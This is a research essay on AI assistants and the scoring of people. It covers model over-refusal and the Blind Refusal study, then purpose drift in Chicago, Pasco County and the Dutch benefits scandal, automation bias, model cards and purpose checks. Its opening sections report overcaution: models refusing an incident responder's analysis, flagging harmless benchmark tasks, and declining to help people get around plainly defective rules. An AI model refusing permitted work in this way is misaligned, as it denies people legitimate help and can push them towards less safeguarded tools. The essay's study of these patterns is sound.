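The false alarms are a problem for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were investigating a break-in by an AI agent and had to submit the attacker's commands for analysis. According to MINT Research (2026), safety filters on leading commercial models blocked the analysis, so the staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that they could run themselves. Live in the Future quotes Hugging Face's complaint that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". GLM-5.2 resisted fewer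 than half of the scenarios on Hall's leaderboard, so a wrong refusal can push a legitimate user towards a model with weaker safeguards against misuse by others.

Claude Fable 5 had similar trouble in outside tests. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that it refused about 35% of the tasks on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed the work to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another version of the same article, reports that this happened on only about 8% of the tasks in a broader index. Anthropic later re-released the model with a new cybersecurity filter that flags more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the model's score on a software benchmark then fell by roughly 10 points, while its results on professional services tasks barely changed.

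Those filters guard against hacking and biological weapons, where a developer may reasonably accept many false alarms, so they are poor evidence of how often Claude would wrongly refuse to score someone. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 very rarely refuse harmless prompts related to the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

It is less clear whether a model can refuse more of the harmful requests without also refusing more of the legitimate ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a study of 32 models in which Cui and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between how safe a model was and how often it refused harmless requests. Such a strong correlation suggests that many developers made their models safer largely by making them more likely to refuse requests in general.

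Anthropic, however, found that Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated less with misuse than Claude Opus 4.7 and also refused fewer legitimate requests. Other AI models tested Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated investigations, and it still occasionally helped with extreme misuse, such as efforts to develop weapons. So a developer can reduce both harmful cooperation and mistaken refusals by building a model that understands requests better. For any one model, though, a stricter setting will still block more legitimate requests along with the harmful ones.

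Live in the Future argues that the models at the top of Hall's leaderboard got there by refusing too broadly. The leaderboard can't settle this, because it doesn't include the legitimate requests that would show whether a model can tell them from coercive ones.

### Whether models weigh a rule's legitimacy

An assistant that spots coercion still has to decide whether the coercion is justified. A tax office that ranks companies for audit is coercing them, and most people support this. An assistant that refused all coercive uses would obstruct much legitimate government, so assistants need some sense of which authorities and rules deserve support.

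Pattison and colleagues tested this sense in the opposite case, where people wanted to get around a rule. They had a model generate 1,290 short requests for help. In most of them, something was clearly wrong with the rule: the body that made it lacked the authority to do so, its content was unjust or absurd, officials applied it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. For comparison, other requests involved a fair rule from a legitimate authority. The researchers sent the requests to 18 versions of models from seven families, and another model graded the replies without knowing which model had written them.

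The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases with a defective rule. That figure includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a lawyer but didn't help with the request. When the rule was fair, the models declined about 96% of the time. A defective rule therefore lowered the refusal rate by only about 20 percentage points, even though the researchers had tried to keep only cases in which any reasonable person would see the injustice at once.

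The risk of misuse explains only part of this. More than half of the cases with defective rules called for information that somebody could misuse in other ways, such as how to get past a security system. In the remaining cases, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

The models often seemed to recognise the problem. In 57.5% of the cases with defective rules, they discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, and most refusals included some such discussion. Human reviewers thought the grading model gave credit for this too readily, so the true figure is probably lower. Pattison and colleagues also cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately internally. If so, a model can judge a request correctly and still give the wrong answer, as Claude may have done when it voiced concern about a program and improved it anyway.

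A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily judge requests better. Grok 4 helped with 58% of requests to get around defective rules, far more than any other model, but it also helped with 33.5% of requests to get around fair ones. That gap of 24.5 points was only slightly larger than the average gap across models, so Grok 4 was mostly just more permissive. Versions of GPT-5.4 helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of requests involving defective rules. Claude and Gemini were best at taking a rule's legitimacy into account, but no model helped readily with requests to get around defective rules while consistently refusing to help get around fair ones.

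These people wanted to escape a rule, not to score anyone, and real disputes are rarely as clear as the invented ones. But a model that treats nearly every rule as binding will tend to favour whoever makes the rules. GPT-5.4 repaired the social credit database in Hall's test, but in the other test it helped only about one person in ten get around a defective rule. The tests used different scenarios, so they only suggest that the same assistant might give more help to an official who maintains an unjust scoring system than to a citizen who wants to escape a bad score.

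## How scores made for one purpose come to serve another

When a deployer requests a score, an assistant can judge only the use the deployer has in mind at the time. But the score remains after the request, and people later use it for purposes other than the one it was made for, which is called purpose drift.

The best-documented cases come from Chicago, Florida and the Netherlands in the 2010s. Officials there used points systems and fairly simple statistical models. That technology is old, but they would probably have misused more accurate scores in much the same way.

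### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013 the Chicago police began a pilot to reduce gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built a model that estimated how likely people with arrest records were to die by homicide. It had only two inputs. The first was how many people arrested with someone had later died by homicide. The second was how many homicide victims had been arrested with one of that person's fellow arrestees, but not with the person directly.

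Police staff reviewed the scores by hand and sent district commanders a list of 426 names. According to a police directive that MeriTalk quotes, the goal was to tell each person about the legal consequences of gun violence and the harm it does to their community.

In *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot for the research organisation RAND, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found that headquarters had given commanders almost no practical guidance. In one of the 22 districts, the commander or a colleague visited people on the list with someone from a charity that arranges services for former offenders. Elsewhere, officers mostly just contacted people on the list more often. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders account for crime in their areas, and the list never came up in over two-thirds of them. When senior officers did give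 advice, it included finding ways to detain people on the list for longer.

The researchers then compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it.

| Outcome over the following year | Likelihood relative to similar people off the list | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Police recorded a street contact | 1.48 | Yes |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | No |
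| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | No |
| Victim of murder | 1.04 | No |

The list didn't measurably protect anyone, but people on it were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The numbers were small, with nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The police said this was because officers had looked through the list for suspects after shootings. Saunders and colleagues thought this explanation more likely than the list having made people more violent, though they couldn't rule out the latter. So a list of people at risk of being killed had become a list of suspects. Fortune (2016) reports that one commentator called it a "data-driven 'most-wanted' list", while Hollywood blamed the way the police had carried out the programme more than the idea behind it.

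The predictions were also weak in absolute terms. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as Chicagoans without a criminal record, but only three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list.

Later versions predicted whether someone would be either the victim or the offender in a shooting, and the police scored far more people. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police scored anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor non-violent offence, but not gunshot victims who had never been arrested.

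Police directives allowed the scores to be used to help decide whom to refer to social services, whom to prosecute more aggressively and whom to target in operations against gangs. Even a referral could lead to coercion, because the person referred might face harsher charges if arrested again.

The scores also reached people outside the department. In 2015 officers began putting them in arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and the county sheriff got direct access. Prosecutors sometimes received defendants' scores, and by 2019 the mayor's office was getting emails that sometimes mentioned whether the people involved in a shooting had one. But senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. The department ended the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants for it.

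The model's makers could have foreseen some of this. They couldn't have known who would get a visit, because they worked with records without names and the police matched the scores to people afterwards. But they knew their client was a police force, so they could have predicted that detectives would consult the list after a shooting. They could also have distinguished between people who were in danger and people who were dangerous, which commanders needed and the first model didn't do. They later added each person's risk factors to help the police choose a response. The emails to the mayor's office would have been much harder to predict.

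### The Pasco County sheriff's lists

The closest case to the school district's crisis list comes from Pasco County, Florida, where the sheriff's office kept two lists. The first drew on the local school district's Early Warning System, which uses grades, attendance and behaviour to identify pupils at risk of failing.

The Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) explains how analysts combined these school records with police records and child-welfare files on abuse and neglect. They removed pupils who were on track in every category and rated the rest. One D was enough to put a pupil "at risk" for course performance, and three absences in a quarter were enough for attendance. The stated aim was to find children likely to "fall into a life of crime" and help them early. The manual told deputies stationed in schools to seek alternatives to arrest where possible, but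 it also encouraged them to use their relationships with pupils to gather intelligence.

The Tampa Bay Times reported in November 2020 that 420 pupils were on this list and that the sheriff's office had not told the pupils or their parents. The office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and free clothes. But one deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen intelligence reports on his dealings with at-risk pupils.

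The schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, said he hadn't known about this use of the data, and that the district's agreement required the sheriff to use it for "official law enforcement purposes". The district had given the police continuing access to its warning labels on these broad terms, so it could easily have foreseen that they would use the labels for policing.

For the second list, of "prolific offenders", the manual's formula used criminal records, not school data. A person needed at least two arrests for certain offences to qualify. Each burglary arrest added three points, and being a suspect in another burglary added one and a half. A gang member's total went up by 10%. Analysts then reviewed the results by hand and chose the top 100.

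Deputies were to offer these people a choice. They could stop offending, with the help of a card listing local services, or face "relentless pursuit, arrest, and prosecution". The plan therefore included coercion from the start, but there were changes in how far deputies took it and whom it affected.

Over five years the programme targeted almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks and fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. A former corporal, Royce Rodgers, said his captain had told him to make the visits aggressive enough that people would want to move away. Of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed, a few were untroubled or grateful, but most found the visits unhelpful or unbearable. The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in property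 crime, but property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby.

In May 2021 the school board and the sheriff agreed to end school deputies' access to grades, attendance, discipline records and the early-warning labels (Pasco County Schools, *Pasco Schools and Sheriff’s Office update agreement regarding information sharing is approved*, 2021). The US Department of Education was investigating the data sharing at the time. Associated Press (2021) reported that one sheriff's analyst on the schools' threat-assessment team kept access.

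Four residents sued over the prolific-offender programme. The court dismissed their equal-protection claim in 2022 but let their other claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. *Case Closed*, which Wilson (2024) wrote for the residents' law firm, reports that in December 2024, just before trial, the sheriff admitted that the programme had violated the residents' constitutional rights in three ways and promised never to revive it. A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

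### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials then checked those with high scores. Honest parents can make mistakes, such as misreporting hours or losing a receipt, but the authority often treated parents whose claims it questioned as if they had committed fraud.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud. It asked them for more evidence but refused to say what was wrong or missing, so they had little chance of clearing their names. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the strain contributed to divorces and mental health problems.

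The model flagged people without Dutch nationality more often, and it adjusted itself over time without meaningful human oversight. The authority should also have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that it still had them for 1.4 million people in May 2018. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker notes that the authority used this information in its automatic risk system and to fight organised fraud, although neither purpose required it. According to EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, when officials suspected some people with links to a particular country, they also searched by hand for every applicant of that nationality.

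The tax authority kept a separate blacklist of 270,000 people to detect fraud, and for over six years it often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters, according to the Dutch privacy regulator, quoted in Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Being on the list also raised a person's risk score for childcare benefit, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so one office used another's unproven suspicions as evidence.

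Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, though Rutte also led the next one. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million for the blacklist.

In this case the organisation that made the scores also used them, so it can't claim that an outside customer misled it. The authority knew which data went into the model and what its officials would see. It could have predicted that officials told only that a claim was high-risk would start looking for a fraudster.

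### Recent uses of language models

Fewer documented cases involve a language model doing the scoring, and much less is publicly known about them. The US Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of its AI uses lists a tool that uses a language model to summarise tips from the public to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and help investigators find the urgent ones. The people named in the tips don't take part in this process, and officers could come to their doors sooner if a tip is marked urgent. This coercive use was the tool's stated purpose, so the case isn't an example of scores being put to a new use.

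In February 2025 the US government asked federal employees by email to list five things they had done the previous week. NBC News reported, citing three unnamed sources, that officials planned to give the replies to a language model to assess whether each person's job was necessary. Elon Musk, who was behind the email, replied that no language model was needed and that the email was basically a check that staff could respond. It isn't clear that anyone lost a job because of a model's assessment. But the reported plan shows how a change of purpose could begin before any score exists, when text that people wrote for one reason is used to rate them.

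NBC News reported in January 2026 that an AI tool ICE used to find applicants with police experience had flagged many who had none, apparently because their CVs contained the word "officer". Some of them took a shorter training course as a result. ICE staff later began checking CVs by hand. NBC's report didn't establish whether the tool was a language model.

The same uncertainty applies to benefits offices. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for benefit advances, and its own fairness analyses found disparities by age and nationality, among other characteristics. Computer Weekly reports that the department has refused to publish more, saying people could exploit the information. Nothing made public shows that the department uses a language model for this. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk profiling,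 whatever the technology.

### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Many safeguards depend on a person noticing when a score is wrong. In the Netherlands, a civil servant had to review every flagged application but wasn't told why the system had given it a high score. The reviewer could reread the file but couldn't check how the model had reached the score.

Experiments show that people often follow a machine even when they can see the evidence for themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced got about 80% right when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

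An experiment on hiring found similar results. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a University of Washington team led by Kyra Wilson had 528 people choose between job candidates. Without AI advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When they got advice from a simulated AI that strongly favoured one race, they followed its preference up to 90% of the time. The participants had no stake in the jobs, so a manager who has to work with the new employee might take more care.

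The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there reports possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016 the worker has seen a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the estimated chance that the child will end up in foster care.

For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and the call workers didn't know. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

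*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the rates at which it investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. The smaller gap shows that the workers weren't just approving the scores, though it doesn't prove that they made better decisions about individual children.

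The call workers had several advantages over the Dutch civil servants. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account, and they were used to judging such reports themselves. In interviews, they described looking at the family's whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the algorithm's limits. Human reviewers are probably much more useful when they have independent information and are truly allowed to disagree.

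Human judgement can also add mistakes. The Pasco sheriff's office named 15-year-old Rio Wojtecki a "Top 5" offender. Analysts and commanders chose people for this category without published criteria. His only charges came from an arrest for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend, and one arrest would apparently have been too few for the office's formula to label him a prolific offender. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months, and more than once acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble.

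Even a careful reviewer may not prevent purpose drift, because someone can check that a score is right without asking whether it should be used this way. For example, an analyst could have confirmed every arrest on the Pasco list and still sent deputies to measure a family's grass.

### Why scores drift

Reusing a score takes almost no effort. Chicago's scores took a research team and federal money to make, but once they were on the police department's dashboard, any officer could look them up, whatever their job. The Pasco manual said that most police departments can't find out which children have poor school records or come from broken homes, but "Fortunately, these records are available to us." A general assistant makes reuse even easier. Someone with a list of pupils for counselling could ask it to add home addresses and sort the names by police district, turning the list into a patrol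 list in a minute.

People also lose track of what a score means as it gets passed along. About 16% of the people with a Chicago score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander guessed 95%, and an intelligence officer said that everyone with a score was in a gang. Some of the confusion came from poor training, since the only material for commanders described an earlier version of the model. The scores were also out of date, as nobody updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. An officer who found a score in an arrest report couldn't tell that it was two years old, or whether it was high because the person had shot someone or had been shot. An assistant's warnings about a ranking may likewise be lost when somebody copies the names out of the chat.

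Officers also face pressure to act on a flag. If they ignore a flagged man who later kills someone, news stories will mention the flag, whereas hardly anyone will notice a needless visit. Managers can add to this pressure by counting visits. Chris Starnes, a former Pasco lieutenant, said supervisors asked at the end of every shift how many checks each squad had made. A former captain said deputies who made too few could lose special assignments. Rodgers, the former corporal, said a supervisor threatened to take away his rank when he raised concerns. All three were suing the sheriff's office, which denied their claims, but their accounts are consistent with the 12,500 checks in its logs.

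Acting on a score can also raise it. In Pasco, any arrest added points, including one deputies made while checking on someone because of an earlier score. People who appeared in five or more criminal reports got extra points even if they were victims or witnesses. The next list could make the first one look more accurate than it was.

### How often it happens

Nobody knows what share of scores are later used for another purpose. The Chicago, Pasco and Dutch cases are well documented because inspectors, reporters and regulators had the time and legal powers to investigate them. Reporters would have no reason to write about a school that used its early-warning list to arrange tutoring and then deleted it.

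Suppose 1,000 agencies keep such lists and the public hears of ten scandals. If every misuse comes to light, 1% of the lists have been misused, but if only one in ten does, 10% have. The higher figure is more plausible because misuse can stay secret for years. The Pasco sheriff had been identifying at-risk children since at least 2011, but the newspaper didn't expose the use of their school and welfare records until 2020.

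A score's drift to a new purpose isn't always harmful. The sheriff in Chicago's county used the police scores in a voluntary programme that taught people in custody to manage anger and resolve conflicts. Lenders' credit scores have become so widely used that, as AI Frontiers points out, people without one can lose access to housing and jobs as well as credit. Some people will think this use reasonable and others will find it unfair, but it doesn't look like a scandal because it happened gradually and mostly in the open.

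To measure drift, researchers would need to choose agencies before anything had gone wrong, then follow every list for several years and record who opened it and what they did with it. Chicago's inspector general recommended that the police keep much of this information, including an inventory of outside agencies with access. Without such records, a developer can learn from these cases what kinds of drift to expect, but can't estimate what share of school districts will pass a counselling list to the police.

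## Whether intended-use statements and purpose checks restrain later users

The simplest safeguard against a score being used for a new purpose is to write down what the score is for and keep the note with it. A stricter safeguard is to require people to state their purpose before they get the score, as American credit bureaus have had to do since 1971. Courts and police departments have tried written cautions, mostly with disappointing results.

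### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a "model card", a record of one or two pages, with every trained model. Its intended-use section covers the intended tasks, the expected users, and the uses that are out of scope. The idea of listing out-of-scope uses came from warning labels on food and toys.

One of their sample cards, for software that rates how rude or disrespectful an online comment is, includes the line "Not intended to make judgments about specific individuals." An employer could still run applicants' old posts through the software and reject the ten applicants rated rudest. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and present cards as one tool among many.

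Model cards were also meant to help people affected by a model seek remedies. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators more than the people affected.

General assistants fit this format badly. A developer can't list every purpose of a model built for many tasks, and "suitable for a wide range of uses" tells a counsellor nothing about October's list of pupils. The statement therefore has to describe the score, and the assistant or the district has to write a new one each time. For the school case it might read:

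> The October 2026 crisis list estimates each pupil's chance of a psychiatric referral or emergency admission by 31 January 2027. It is for the district's counsellors to use in deciding whom to invite to a voluntary conversation, not for discipline, police visits or anything else a family cannot refuse. About six in seven flagged pupils will not be in crisis, and the list misses about 40 pupils who will be. The list should be deleted by 31 January 2027, and anyone who wants to use it for another purpose should ask the head of pupil services first.

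Chicago's officers could have used the outcome and the date.

An intended-use statement does not bind anyone by itself, although EU law attaches duties to a system's "intended purpose". The table compares such statements with other ways of limiting use.

| | Whom it reaches | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Anyone who receives it with the model or score | Nothing, unless a law, contract or workplace rule refers to it |
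| Licence term | Anyone who copies or runs the model under the licence | The owner can withdraw permission or sue |
| Contractual ban | The customer who signed | The developer can close the account or sue |
| Warning beside a score | Whoever sees the number | Nothing, unless another rule requires readers to heed it |

If the district forwards its list to the police, the officer who opens it has not signed a contract with the developer. The intended-use statement may be the only limit the officer sees, but the officer isn't bound by it.

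### Whether anyone reads them

Developers of popular models often write intended-use statements. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards sampled from Hugging Face. Some statements are too vague to restrain anyone. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) gives the example of Falcon-180B, a language model whose card lists "Production use without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. Almost any deployer could decide that its own assessment was adequate.

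There is much less evidence about readers. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one interviewee said that some people read documentation only when they run into a challenge, and wondered how many would read a whole card in advance while on the job. This is one person's impression, but it suggests why an intended-use statement might not prevent purpose drift. Someone who uses a counselling list for patrols has no technical problem that would send them back to the documentation.

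*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards. The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, which was moderately correlated with more downloads. Good documentation may therefore attract users, but download counts don't measure whether anyone followed it.

### Written cautions in Wisconsin

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A corrections officer's sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses an interview and a person's criminal history to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. Loomis got six years in prison and five years of supervision.

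The state's Department of Corrections had already instructed judges, in an intended-use statement for these reports, that risk scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis' record.

Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him but set conditions for future cases. Judges may not use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain what else independently supports the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must also carry a written notice with these cautions:

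- The company has kept secret how it calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately label minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

These conditions are hard for even a willing judge to follow, because the court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison. If a judge diverts one of two prison-bound offenders because of a low score, the other goes to prison partly because of a high score. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score would make someone much less likely to avoid prison.

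*State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, predicted that the notice would fail. A judge who learns that studies "have raised questions" still doesn't know how much to discount a score, and can't work it out if the method is secret. People also tend to anchor on a number, moving their own estimate towards it even if it is weak evidence.

Experiments mostly support that prediction. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using fifty past cases with known outcomes. As Max Planck Law summarises the results, the warnings changed people's estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Plainer language didn't help, and neither did information about how inaccurate the predictions were. People became clearly less likely to follow the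 advice only when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and rewards for accuracy. That change was for the worse, because people resisted the advice more when it was closer to the truth.

*The effects of mixing machine learning and human judgement* (2019) tested the court's caution about minority offenders. Participants who saw COMPAS scores without the caution predicted reoffending correctly 51.0% of the time, compared with 53.5% for those who saw both, a difference that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, the researchers raised or lowered the scores by up to three points on the ten-point scale. Participants who saw the lowered scores rated the same defendants' risk 42% lower, on average, than those who saw the raised ones.

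Real judges may be harder to sway than these volunteers. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of a pretrial tool, in which judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and concludes that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores, but appeared to use the scores less over time. The judges were also systematically lenient with young defendants despite their high risk.

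Judges can therefore set a score aside, but in that study they seem to have done so because of a long-standing belief that young defendants deserve leniency. The most direct test would be to compare Wisconsin sentences before and after the court required its notice, and none of this research does that.

### Face-recognition matches

Some police departments have gone further than a notice and banned relying on a face-recognition match alone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found 23 departments with records detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies. The 23 aren't a random sample, because few departments keep such records and some refused to share them, so the national rate could be higher or lower.

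In St Louis, official policy described facial recognition matches as "nonscientific" and barred officers from using them as the sole basis for a decision. A detective investigating an assault on a train platform uploaded a blurry picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask. The software returned several faces, including Christopher Gatlin's. Officers then showed six photographs to the victim, who remembered almost nothing because of a brain injury. The victim at first set Gatlin's picture aside, and chose it only after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release, and needed more than two years to clear his name.

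The detectives had a witness as well as a match, but the witness was not independent of the software. Wessler (2024), in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, argues that police can make an unreliable match worse even when they heed a warning to investigate further. The software looks for a face that resembles the suspect's, so a witness who sees that face among filler photographs is likely to choose it, even if it belongs to the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union, where Wessler works, says this problem contributed to three wrongful arrests in Detroit. It represented one of the people arrested.

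A rule requiring users to find more evidence works only if the score doesn't influence that evidence. If a school tells a teacher that a pupil is on the crisis list and then asks whether the pupil has seemed troubled, the teacher's answer is much weaker evidence than if the school had asked first.

### Purpose checks at credit bureaus

The Fair Credit Reporting Act makes people do something before they get a report. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which are mainly credit bureaus and firms that run background checks. OpenJurist's *15 USC 1681e* reproduces the section on procedures, which requires these steps:

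1. The user identifies itself.
2. The user certifies why it wants the report. The Act's permitted purposes include lending, hiring, insurance and debt collection.
3. The user certifies that it will not use the report for anything else.
4. Before giving a new user a report, the agency makes a reasonable effort to verify the user's identity and stated purpose.
5. The agency withholds the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the user's real purpose isn't a permitted one.

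Firms that resell reports must identify the final user and get the same promises, according to PolicyRisk. The Act also protects the person in the report. An employer needs an applicant's written permission to get one, and anyone who turns a person down because of a report must tell them so and name the agency.

The certificates matter because lying on one is risky. Someone who knowingly obtains a report under false pretences can go to prison for up to two years. An agency or user that wilfully breaks the Act can owe each affected person either their actual losses or between $100 and $1,000, and sometimes punitive damages. If it was negligent, it owes actual losses.

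Agencies have still failed to check buyers properly. In 2006 ChoicePoint, a data broker, agreed to pay $15 million after criminals posing as businesses got access to the records of more than 163,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the company had missed obvious signs, such as applicants who gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. In 2012 Equifax settled FTC charges that it had sold lists of people who were behind on their mortgages to firms with no permitted purpose, some of which resold them to companies that targeted people in financial distress.

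Another company, Spokeo, had marketed online profiles of people to recruiters, then changed its terms in 2010 to prohibit uses covered by the Act. The FTC objected that Spokeo had done nothing to ensure that existing customers stopped, and the company paid $800,000 in 2012. In all three cases the seller had made it easy for regulators to find fault. A customer who certifies one purpose and pursues another is much harder to catch, so nobody knows how often that happens.

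### What an assistant or its developer could copy

An assistant can ask questions, but most of the other steps need the developer.

| Step | What the assistant can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the user | Ask, without being able to check | Verify business accounts |
| Certify a purpose | Ask who will receive the scores and what they will do | Require an answer before enabling bulk scoring of people |
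| Promise no other use | Write the limit into the file | Make the promise a term of the contract |
| Verify the purpose | Notice if the code or data contradicts the answer | Check licences, websites and references |
| Withhold the result | Decline if the answer is plainly false | Suspend or close the account |

The developer couldn't copy the threat of prison, because that takes legislation. It also has less bargaining power than a credit bureau. A bureau has information that a lender can't easily get elsewhere, but the school district already has the pupils' file and only needs someone to analyse it. If the developer demands too much paperwork, the district can use a different model.

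A purpose check also screens for permitted uses, and some of those are unkind to the person scored. A debt collector, for example, can lawfully get a credit report on someone against that person's wishes. A developer that wanted to treat supportive and coercive uses differently would have to ask what will happen to the scored person, and the Act's categories would be only a partial guide.

Even a check that most bad users pass can be worthwhile. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 districts would pass their lists to the police, and helping every district had a net value of −300. Suppose the assistant asks each district to certify that only counsellors will see the list, and 13 of the 50 give up because they don't want to put a lie in writing. With the same values, helping the rest is worth

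950 − (37 × 25) = 25

So the check turns a loss into a small gain even though nearly three-quarters of the coercive districts lie and get their lists. The gain disappears if 25 legitimate districts also give up, which is a reason to keep the question short and ask it only when the scores could do serious harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how many users would lie to an assistant.

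### When software keeps only the number

Both statements and questions assume that a person reads the assistant's reply. But a district's program that sends pupils' records one at a time might require every reply to have exactly two fields:

`{"pupil": 4471, "risk": 0.14}`

This format has no place for a caveat. If the assistant adds one anyway, the program may discard it or reject the whole reply as an error. If the program accepts the reply, it copies only 0.14 into a spreadsheet or turns it into a red mark on a counsellor's screen, so people might never see the warning, however good it is or however often the assistant repeats it.

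People drop caveats too. In the complaint against Gatlin, police wrote only that he "has been identified", not how, and officers in another department reported an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". But the detectives who wrote these statements had at least seen where the match came from, whereas when software drops the caveat, the person who acts on the score may never have had a chance to read it.

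Asking about purpose also fails when the reply goes to a program built to receive a number, because the program can't answer a question. The deployer has to state the purpose earlier, in its contract or in the system prompt. A developer could offer a scoring format that requires a purpose and an expiry date in every request and repeats both in separate fields of every reply.

The assistant can do something similar if the district asks it to write the program. It could name the column "counselling_priority" instead of "risk" and make the program print the intended-use statement at the top of every exported list. A column name is more likely to survive copying than a paragraph, but an engineer can rename or delete it in seconds. There seems to be no good estimate of how often software discards such warnings.

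### Assigning blame

Defenders of intended-use statements can reply that a rule may be useful even if people break it. Speed limits, for example, help to convict speeding drivers. Similarly, an intended-use statement makes it harder for someone who misuses a score to claim that they didn't know better, and on Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, knowing better increases their responsibility.

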